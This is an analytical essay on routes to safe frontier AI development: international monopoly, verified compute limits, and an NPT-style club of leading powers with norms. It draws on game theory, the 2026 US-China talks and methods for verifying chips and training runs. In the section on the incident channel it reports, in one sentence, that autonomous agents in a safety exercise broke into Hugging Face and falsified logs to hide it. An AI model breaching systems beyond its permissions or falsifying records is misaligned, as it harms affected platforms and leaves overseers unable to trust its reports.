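# Comparing an international monopoly, verified limits and international norms as routes to safe AI development

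## The problem and the three routes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them, nearly all American, Chinese or British, and governments now see the systems as a source of economic and military power. Companies and states racing to build the best system have a reason to give up safety precautions so they can develop faster than their rivals. Researchers and officials have proposed three international remedies. One leaves the technology with a few leading powers, which keep it from spreading and follow shared norms for its use. Another limits what anyone may develop and uses inspections to check compliance. The most ambitious gives a single international body exclusive control of the most advanced development.

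An international monopoly is the most ambitious of the three routes. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue that it would need less invasive monitoring than verified limits, though it might erode national sovereignty. Even if they are right, rivals might never agree to create such a body, and it might not last.

### Why national rules fall short

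Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company, used AI techniques to search for toxic molecules. Within a few hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many with a predicted toxicity far above it. A country that forbids such searches at home gains little if anyone can run them from abroad. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that national regulation may fail to protect even the nation that adopts it, because people use AI products across borders and the effects of accidents and misuse cross borders too.

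Strict domestic rules can also weaken a country's position abroad. Ho and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation already appeal to national competitiveness, and they think this pressure may grow as AI systems improve. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), every major player professes support for "responsible AI" but delays or dilutes concrete constraints while competing for the lead.

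### Coordination game or Prisoner's Dilemma

Some problems between states are milder than this. Suppose two countries each gain 2 if their companies test AI systems to the same standard, and 0 if the standards differ. Once both have adopted a standard, neither can do better by dropping it, so nobody has to police it. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Professional bodies and published norms can largely solve such problems. Failure mainly means waste, which Emery-Xu and colleagues compare to running two internets in parallel.

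In a race, each side gains by leaving an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that each choose whether to pause frontier development or advance in secret. In each cell, the first number is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

A does better by advancing whether B pauses (3.2 instead of 2.5) or advances (1.0 instead of 0.6). The same is true for B. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would each get if both paused.

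The numbers come from a calculation in which Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving. Strategic control is worth a further 4, which the two countries share equally if both pause or both advance, and which goes entirely to a country that advances alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Gan subtracts 0.8 for development and 0.2 for pausing. If both pause, each country gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. If one succeeds in advancing secretly, it gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 and the other gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. If both advance, each gets 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. Gan offers the calculation as an illustration and concedes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

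Governments can end up in the bottom right-hand cell without being reckless. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows capability growth, a state that does more of it while its rival does not becomes less secure by this measure, so both states cut safety work to the lowest viable level.

Researchers disagree about whether the AI race has this structure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that advocates of racing see a Prisoner's Dilemma, but argue that these advocates understate the dangers of a race and overstate what the winner would get. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. In that game, mutual cooperation and mutual racing are both stable, and a state does best by cooperating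 if it expects the other to cooperate.

Under Gan's formula, with everything else fixed, the lone racer's payoff falls below 2.5 once the risk of catastrophe when a single country advances exceeds 34 per cent. Cheating on a rival that keeps its word is then no longer worthwhile. The dilemma can also disappear when the risk is low. With the payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players do better than two safe ones until the maximum risk of disaster passes about 13 per cent. No one has measured such probabilities for real AI development, and governments will in any case act on what they believe them to be.

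Several of these games can also occur at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theoretic test scenarios for AI safety, classifies capability races as a Prisoner's Dilemma, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt and standard-setting as a coordination game. A regime is harder to design for a Prisoner's Dilemma, because norms alone may not hold and states need rewards, sanctions and some way to know what the other side is doing. In a trust dilemma, states still need that knowledge but have less to punish.

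### Accidents, misuse and structure

A race matters for safety because it changes how carefully people build AI. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) call this kind of danger structural risk and distinguish it from the more familiar risks of accidents and misuse. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way that nobody intended. Misuse happens when someone uses a system unethically, most clearly when they act maliciously. Structural risk arises when a technology and the competition around it push even competent and well-meaning people towards dangerous choices.

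Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the example of the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. These incentives were a structural cause of the accident. A national regulator can change such incentives, but countries have no common authority that can do the same between them, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the international problem is harder.

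Emery-Xu and colleagues apply the same distinction to future systems. They class AI that seeks power against its makers' intentions as an accident risk, AI-enabled biological weapons as a misuse risk, and a greater danger of war and weaker nuclear deterrence as structural risks. A remedy can work against one kind of risk but not another. For instance, limiting how many people have access to AI helps against someone who wants to poison others, but does little about two great powers that each fear falling behind.

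### Compute as the control point

Making an AI system takes data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in operations (FLOP) or specialised chips. An agreement about AI development needs something measurable, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is the best candidate. They rate each input by how easily outsiders can detect it, how easily its owner can keep others from using it, how easily it can be measured, and how few firms supply it. They rate compute high on all four properties, and neither data nor algorithms high on any.

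The reasons are largely physical. Training a frontier system takes thousands of chips or more, in a large data centre that uses a lot of power. Developers can't use the same chip capacity at the same time, whereas anyone who has downloaded a paper or a dataset can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A few companies also dominate the supply of chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, ASML made all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines on which the leading manufacturer, TSMC, relied, and Nvidia held more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors.

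Controlling compute is less effective once training is over. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the computing cost of many frontier applications at around 100 million dollars in 2024 and the cost of a single use at as little as a few cents, so far more people can run a system than can build one. If someone steals or publishes the trained model, inspectors will struggle to find the copies. Training also becomes harder to control over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so a cap set at a fixed number of operations would allow increasingly capable systems.

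### Who governs, and when

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort the possible regimes by who enforces them and by the stage at which they intervene. The stages are development (building a system), proliferation (its spread to more actors) and deployment (its use).

| | Professions and industry | States | International bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Research guardrails, as after the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA | National verification of technology caps | International verification |
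| Proliferation | Publication norms | Non-proliferation regime | International monopoly |
| Deployment | Soft law and best practice | National standards | International regulation |

People who think AI is very dangerous tend to favour the early interventions at the top of the table, because these leave later chances to catch what they miss. Early intervention may also be easier to enforce, because fewer actors can build a frontier system than can use one. The choice of enforcer depends on the actors' incentives. Professions can restrain their members when the threat of disgrace is enough to deter them, but they have little influence over a government that expects to gain a military advantage.

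The norms route, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call NPT+ after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, starts from non-proliferation. A few powers hold the technology and use export controls and other inducements to keep it from spreading. They follow shared norms for its use and compensate the countries left out, perhaps with access to finished systems. These powers remain free to develop what they like.

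Verified limits are in the development row. The parties accept caps on AI development, with checks strong enough for rivals to rely on. States may enforce the caps themselves while a third party monitors compliance, or an international body may have powers such as a veto over large training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a current example. Its draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, and would support both countries' independent efforts to verify compliance.

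An international monopoly is one internationally governed body with exclusive control of the most advanced AI development. The idea goes back to the failed Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 for atomic energy. It is in the proliferation row because its defining feature is the number of actors that hold the technology, in this case one. Limiting development would be a separate decision, though one that is easier to carry out with a single developer.

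Domestic regulation belongs under national standards. The EU's AI Act, for example, mainly governs how companies deploy certain kinds of AI. Such laws can reduce the risks that firms create, but states find them hard to enforce against secretive defence establishments, and some exempt national security. Hegemony, the fourth possibility that Emery-Xu and colleagues consider, also puts frontier AI under one dominant actor, but unlike an international monopoly it doesn't have the agreement of the others. A single state or firm dominates because of economies of scale, a widening lead or a temporary advantage that it manages to lock in.

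### What "easier" can mean

A route is easier to monitor if outsiders need to see less of what a state does. It is easier to agree on if fewer governments must consent, or if they have to give up less. It is easier to sustain if the parties still have reason to comply after the technology and the balance of power have changed. A route can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. A state can impose export controls without other states' consent, but the group of states behind the controls may fail if its own members keep racing. A monopoly might spare states close supervision of their training runs, but it would be hard to agree on because the great powers would have to give up their own frontier development.

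Emery-Xu and colleagues give no single ranking of the routes. They write in their abstract that it is too soon to tell which is most feasible, but towards the end they choose NPT+, mainly because it has precedents and disturbs the balance of power least.

Whether an agreement lasts depends heavily on two intervals. Detection time is how long a violation runs before others discover it. Breakout time is how long a violator needs to gain a decisive advantage. Detection time plus the time others need to respond must be shorter than breakout time. In Gan's illustration, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has paused. If catching up counts as decisive, a detection time of ten months leaves the leader two months to restart development. Retaliation in the next round, the usual remedy for cheating in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, does not help if the first violation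 settles the contest. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore judges an agreement's stability by how much the first defector would improve its chance of winning the race.

Each route raises five questions. Which risks does it cover: accidents in development, misuse by outsiders, or the pressure to race? What must others be able to observe: where chips are, or what they are used for? Whose consent does it need, and could one great power block it by refusing? Who holds power once it exists, and who could capture that power? What position would each party be in if the arrangement collapsed? Governments will probably raise the last question early, because a state that has given up its own computing capacity would re-enter the race from behind.

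## International norms and a club of leading powers

### Norms among professionals

In 1975 a carefully chosen group of scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide how to work safely with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Researchers had already stopped the work under a strict moratorium. The participants largely agreed on measures to contain the risks, and their agreement helped the research resume within guidelines and shaped the field's later standards. The moratorium was meant from the start as a temporary pause rather than a ban, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the scientists themselves were the most determined to end it.

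The organisers kept the matter inside the profession by sticking to technical questions as far as they could and avoiding legal enforcement unless they absolutely needed it. A scientist who ignored the rules therefore mainly risked the disapproval of colleagues. This approach let people who understood the work write the rules, but it gave the public little say. Some experts were also unimpressed. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who attended, complained that almost nobody there had experience handling pathogens.

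Restraint of this kind can matter a great deal. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Louis Turner not to publish the idea for a plutonium bomb. The idea might have interested Germany, among others, because such a bomb does not require separating isotopes. A private group, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, now proposes to screen orders for synthetic DNA. It says 94 per cent of countries have no national oversight of research that could serve both peaceful and harmful ends. A government that expects frontier AI to shift the balance of power would give up far more by holding back than the publication or sale at stake in cases like these.

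Disapproval also works only on people who care about it. The Asilomar rules did not prevent the later creation of gene-edited babies. In wartime, national loyalty can override the ideals of a profession or a movement. On May Day 1914 workers marched through Vienna for peace, and three months later many of them marched calling for death to the Serbs. Commercial pressure can have a similar effect. Microsoft and Google both fired members of their AI ethics teams as competition intensified. When AI researchers held their own Asilomar conference, they published principles but adopted no concrete measures to contain risk.

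Professional norms also work only if people in the field agree on what to prevent. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect social pressure to become more effective as professions become better connected, but to remain too weak to hold back a technology that could make a firm extremely rich or a state much stronger. Company pledges to pause development depend on the same kind of restraint.

### What NPT+ adds

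NPT+ uses state power to support its three parts: non-proliferation, norms of use and compensation for those left out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how non-proliferation and compensation fit together. States without nuclear weapons promise not to develop them and accept invasive inspections, and in return they get help with peaceful nuclear energy.

Compensation might be easier to provide with AI. A club could let outsiders use its systems through an application programming interface (API), which would let them send requests and receive answers while the model stays on the club's computers. This arrangement favors the club, because it can cut off access whenever it likes.

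Many outsiders may accept such terms anyway. Chatham House, a British think tank, finds that most developing countries lack frontier capabilities and put access to the technology ahead of writing their own rules for it. It adds that middle powers are less keen on strict governance because they worry about being left out of an AI economy. A club that offered reliable access would give these governments what they say they want, though insulting terms might give them a reason to build their own systems.

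One state can impose controls alone if others depend on something it supplies. The United States, for example, can restrict chip exports well beyond its borders because companies throughout the semiconductor supply chain use American software to design chips. A company that breaks the rules could lose access to that software.

States can also coordinate without a treaty. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states exchange information and police the transfer of many kinds of weapons and their ingredients to states outside the group. The arrangement is informal, but Emery-Xu and colleagues report that it has a reputation for being very successful. The Australia Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime are other examples.

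A treaty such as the NPT goes further because it puts obligations on states outside the club as well as on its members. States also suffer politically for breaking a treaty, which makes their assurances more believable. This matters because a country will give up a weapon only if it believes it will get the promised benefits in return. But the major powers have found it hard to agree on formal treaties with each other in recent decades.

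### Less consent and less inspection

NPT+ requires little of the great powers, which could most easily block it. They keep their systems and data centres, and nobody examines what they train. One state can impose export controls on its own, and an informal group needs only its members' agreement. A treaty also needs the consent of the excluded states, so the compensation has to be good enough to persuade them.

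The arrangement still involves inspection, but mostly of the weaker parties. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance with the NPT, mainly inspects regional powers. The great powers have never submitted to anything so intrusive. AI might require even less inspection, since a country that can't get enough advanced chips has little to inspect.

A club also appeals to whoever is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare states in a technology race to people in John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" thought experiment, who choose rules without knowing their own position in society. A state that can't tell whether it will win has reason to prefer rules that limit the race and protect the loser. As it becomes more confident of winning, it may want weaker rules, or rules that limit who else can take part.

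President Trump's remarks after his summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026 fit this description. He claimed an American lead of at least a year and told reporters he was "not looking to open it up", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A government that believes it has such a lead has a reason to support non-proliferation but little reason to accept limits on itself.

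### How a club loses its grip

A club that refuses to supply a technology gives outsiders a reason to make it themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubted in 2024 that American chip controls would stay effective over the medium term, because other countries were developing alternative design software. By November 2026 the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was the H200, from the second tier of Nvidia's range. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of them while the country built its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). If he is right, the controls have gained time, but they may also have helped create the industry that will eventually make them ineffective.

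Countries can also use a technology without possessing it. Chinese companies have been able to rent computing power from data centres abroad, and on 16 November the US Commerce Department took steps to restrict access to advanced chips by this route. Each extension of the rules covers more companies in more countries, so a unilateral policy increasingly depends on other governments. Trained systems are even harder to contain once someone steals or publishes them because, unlike enriched uranium, they can be downloaded.

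The club's own members may also weaken the rules, because sales to outsiders are profitable. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling none, but that if the Americans didn't sell chips, the Chinese would "make them themselves". Bessent played down the disagreement within the US government, but an informal group would have to settle the same question among dozens of governments.

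Non-proliferation can still be useful, because even a control that works for only a few years could give the leading powers time to agree on norms of use. But those norms would have to govern countries that are still free to build whatever they like.

### Whether the incentive to take risks levels off

Norms among the leading powers are much easier to keep if the incentive to take risks levels off. When each advance is worth less to a state than the one before, the next advance is eventually not worth a dangerous shortcut, and the state would avoid shortcuts even without a norm against them. If advances never lose their value, complying with the norm goes against the members' interests for as long as the technology keeps improving.

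Nuclear weapons are the encouraging case. Once enough of a state's arsenal would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker, another warhead adds little, because the state's enemies already have an overwhelming reason not to attack. It also loses little when a rival builds more. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and those of the United States and Russia at more than 5,000 each. China has not needed to rush unsafe weapons into service to catch up, even though its stockpile is roughly an eighth the size of either.

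Even so, the United States and Russia hold thousands more warheads than this reasoning seems to require. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between them, expired in February 2026. China's smaller arsenal gives it less incentive to accept limits on warhead numbers. So levelling off makes it safer for a state to stay behind, but it doesn't by itself produce an agreement.

In a simple example with invented numbers, a state developing AI can take each step carefully or take it sooner by cutting corners. Each shortcut carries a 2 per cent chance of a disaster that would mean a loss of 100 for the state, so the expected loss is 2. If the gain from each shortcut is half the gain from the last, it eventually falls below 2, and further shortcuts are no longer worth the risk. But if the gain starts above 2 and never falls, the state always has a reason to take another shortcut.

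| Shortcut | Expected loss | Gain if gains halve | Gain if gains never fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 16 |

If each shortcut brings half the gain of the one before, the state takes three. A fourth would only break even, and a fifth would leave it worse off. By the time it stops, the state has run a total risk of disaster of about 6 per cent. It loses nothing by following a norm against further shortcuts, so it will comply even without monitoring.

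If the gain from each shortcut stays at 16, every shortcut looks worth taking. By the thirty-fifth shortcut, the chance that a disaster has happened is above one half. To deter the state, others would have to be able to detect its shortcuts and threaten a penalty worth more than 14 for each one. A norm without inspections or penalties is therefore unlikely to work here, even though the state is fully aware of the danger.

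The state avoids a shortcut when the gain is smaller than the expected loss. If every shortcut gained it only 1, it would take none. If disasters became more harmful as systems became more capable, the state would stop taking shortcuts once the loss from a disaster exceeded 800, even if each shortcut still gained it 16. A race could therefore slow down because governments became more frightened, even if the prizes did not shrink.

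It is hard to tell which of these worlds is closer to the real one. The benefit of better AI probably does level off in some military uses. Once a system recognises nearly every vehicle in a drone image, a better one can't add much. A lead won by cutting corners may also be brief, since Emery-Xu and colleagues found in 2024 that rivals could often replicate an AI achievement within months.

They also describe how this could change. A system that produces new technical insights could help its owner build the next system, and a firm with the best product attracts more customers and money, so its lead would grow. Chatham House describes the main goal of US-Chinese competition as a form of AI that would give the winner an advantage its rivals could not match. A government that believes such AI is possible expects the last step towards it to be worth more than all the earlier ones combined, so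 its incentive to take risks rises as it gets closer.

Nuclear weapons might also give countries a minimum level of security as AI advances. A country with a secure arsenal could tolerate falling behind in AI if it were sure that its missiles would still deter an attack. That assurance may not last. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a RAND workshop that suggested near-term AI could undermine nuclear stability, even between the United States and China. If AI helps one side find the other's submarines and missile launchers, a country that falls behind in AI no longer has a secure arsenal.

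NPT+ therefore looks much more promising if AI turns out to be a powerful but ordinary military technology. If the leading powers think they are racing for a decisive advantage, non-proliferation helps somewhat by reducing the number of racers, but those that remain still have reason to cut corners on safety.

### A club without its second member

Emery-Xu and colleagues envision the great powers as members of the same club. The club would need both the United States and China, because they are far ahead of everyone else. But American policy in 2026 treats China as an outsider. Export law binds the companies that sell chips, and through them restricts China, which never agreed to the rules.

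In November the United States signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. When a reporter asked about it, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed and exclusive "small circles", as 曾 (2026) reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. Chatham House sees the American-led coalition Pax Silica as part of a wider shift towards alliances based more on economic capabilities and supply-chain security than on shared democratic values. Such a coalition can deny chips to a rival, but has no obvious way to make the rival follow norms for using AI systems that the rival builds itself.

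Trump has also announced penalties for American companies that try to build data centres abroad. These penalties would keep more of the physical technology in the United States, but they would leave partners with less of their own and could make them less willing to accept the compensation part of the bargain.

### The US-China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have started with talks as a step towards norms that include China. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led a first dialogue on AI in September 2026. They held it within the existing framework for trade talks, according to 央视新闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November.

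The governments left most of the details open. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet did not define "incident". The two governments did not quite settle what to call the technology either. Mint reported in *US-China AI hotline?* that the White House announced both leaders had agreed on Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", whereas Beijing said only that it respected the American wording.

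An incident channel could still be useful. During a safety exercise earlier in 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If something similar hit Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate American attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not attacking.

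Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that such a channel would first require each government to make its own leading AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and employ technical staff to handle the messages. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary based partly on conversations with people close to the negotiations, sets out a similar agenda. It adds reporting deadlines and consequences for a side that fails to report, and these consequences would make the channel more like a rule.

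A channel deals with accidents after they happen. It does little about the pressure to cut corners that makes them more likely, though regular contact might reduce each side's fear of what the other is doing. Bessent also expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could help both sides develop AI more safely without slowing either down.

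### What came out of November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is the clearest example so far of a norm of use between the two leading AI powers. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding, as Bessent described it, covers a much wider range of operations.

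The agreement between the US and Chinese leaders is also very loose. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks mentioned it. The Chinese foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or someone would have to confirm each strike. A commander who approves only the operation might leave thousands of later decisions to a machine. Neither government has said how the other could check its compliance.

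Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of their content or timing. The separate AI dialogue was to follow the summit. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, gives 27 November as the date both sides confirmed. It remains unconfirmed whether the meeting took place or produced anything.

None of the understandings between Washington and Beijing binds either government. The dialogue and the channel give the two governments ways to talk, and the military understanding is a spoken commitment that a later president could drop. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so a signatory can abandon it without breaking the law. American export controls are legally binding, as is the NPT for the states that joined it, but neither sets rules for how the leading powers develop AI.

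These modest results may be close to the most that the two countries can currently agree on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said this of the September summit, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, has said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both countries at present. Washington sees no reason to restrain its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home, and Beijing cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes.

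## How limits on AI development could be verified

Verified limits would have to give the United States and China a way to check on each other, which their understandings of 2026 lack. Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that many agreements could be verified even at short notice, provided that governments let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

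The two positions are compatible, because most of the technical methods need years of development but inspectors with enough access can do much of the same work today. A government that is willing to show inspectors less has to wait longer for technology that can prove its compliance without revealing more.

### Who enforces the cap

If states enforce a cap themselves, the American and Chinese governments each police their own developers, and each needs to know whether the other is enforcing the cap. Under the START treaties on nuclear weapons, each side similarly carried out its own reductions and accepted procedures that gave the other reasonable assurance that it had done so.

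An international body would review each large training run before it began and could veto it. This would catch a careless developer earlier and stop a government from quietly approving a favoured company's run. But developers would have to show foreigners their plans, and perhaps their code and data, in advance.

Covert projects will not seek permission, so under either arrangement someone must still find the chips and establish what they are being used for. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide this work into supervising chips in monitored facilities, ensuring that new chips go to such facilities, and finding chips hidden elsewhere. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the attention goes to chips already under supervision, though they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

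### How long a forbidden run takes

Detection and response must together take less time than breakout. To illustrate how much time that allows, suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, which many proposals use as a unit of measurement. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP then takes about 29,000 chip-days, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million.

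| Chips | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

These figures assume that chips lose no efficiency when they work together in large numbers, so real runs would take somewhat longer.

Suppose also that the agreement bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but that a decisive advantage takes 10²⁶. Someone with 10,000 hidden chips would break the cap within three days, almost certainly before anyone noticed, but would need another nine months to reach 10²⁶. Others could use that time to find them and respond. A cap set far below the dangerous level can therefore work even if inspectors don't notice right away when someone breaks it, although with 100,000 hidden chips the whole project would take only a month.

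### Chip registries

A registry records who owns each AI chip and where it is. Owners report their chips, inspectors check a random sample, and cameras show whether anyone moves chips between visits. A registry can reveal that chips are missing, but not what the remaining ones compute. Other governments can also learn from it where a country keeps its computing power and how much it has. Scher and Thiergart rate registries as highly feasible and think they could be ready within a year.

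Sampling is much better at finding large gaps than small ones. If 10 per cent of the chips on a list are missing, inspectors who check 30 at random have about a 96 per cent chance of noticing. If 1 per cent are missing, the chance is 26 per cent, and inspectors need to check about 300 chips to raise it to 95 per cent. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 1 per cent is 1,000 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month.

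New chips are easier to track than old ones. Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 plants that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need. Monitors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. But millions of AI chips were already in use before anyone proposed registering them.

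Chips could also report their own location. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal and time its reply, and a fast reply would show that the chip was nearby. This would reveal only the chip's general location, without a visit to its owner. But each chip would identify itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted it could make another machine answer in the chip's place. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected that it would take at least two years to develop chips secure enough to resist a capable state. A separate secure processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with an existing chip, might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

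### Finding undeclared data centres

A registry contains only what owners declare or others find. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate data centres that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the rest but that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

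Satellites can search for data centres without a country's consent, and they expose much less than an inspector would. Data centres are usually recognisable by their cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100s or their equivalent draws about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooled equipment that looks unusual on such a small building. A facility with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or hotel. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container, with no noticeable cooling equipment outside.

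In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that recognises data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They caution that their limit of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Small sites are also hard to find in electricity records, which outsiders can see only with a utility's cooperation. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, but it could belong to a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill.

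These limits apply to owners who are not trying to hide. If they are, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be hard to conceal.

Advances in distributed training could let a violator train a model across several small, networked data centres instead of in one large building. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each might all go undetected by satellites, and at full efficiency they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. Scher and Thiergart therefore put more trust in tracking chips than in searching for buildings.

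### Checking declared training runs

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check what chips have been used for, provided inspectors know the chips exist. The chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory, and the developer keeps records of its training runs, including the code, the data and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector picks a snapshot and asks the developer which run produced it. The inspector can then repeat a short stretch of that run and see whether the result matches the records.

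This detects false declarations. It also helps inspectors work out how much of a data centre's computing time they can account for. If the unexplained time is too short for a forbidden run, the operator has complied. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, the remaining 15,000 are about half of what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs. After two months, there is enough unexplained time to hide the entire run. With 100,000 chips and the same share unexplained, there is enough after six days.

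The same 5 per cent gap matters much less under a higher cap. At the data centre with 10,000 chips, the gap would take almost 16 years to add up to 10²⁶ FLOP. A low cap gives earlier warning but requires much more complete records.

To repeat a training run, an inspector needs the developer's code, data and model, which are its most valuable secrets. Shavit's method therefore works best with a data centre that both sides trust not to leak. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and nobody has built such a data centre for this purpose.

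### Confidential computing and network monitoring

Harack and colleagues describe how a neutral data centre could check a developer's work without revealing it. Hardware at the developer's site produces cryptographic commitments, short strings that are each tied to a particular piece of data but don't reveal it. The developer sends these strings to the other side and later supplies the code and data to the data centre, which confirms that they match the strings. The other side's tests then run inside the centre, and only the results leave it.

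Confidential computing is one way to produce the commitments. This feature of some recent AI chips runs a program in a protected environment, so that outsiders can confirm which program ran without seeing the data. It can detect a computation that differs from the declared one, and in principle it reveals only the answer to the question the parties agreed to ask.

Leading chips already have the feature, so governments could start using it soon, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would resist a determined state with physical access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the more ambitious tools, including on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of compliant training, do not yet exist in a form suitable for governance.

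New security features on the chips themselves would take years to spread and might require help from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. A rival would also worry about back doors, and Harack and colleagues note that nobody can examine the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

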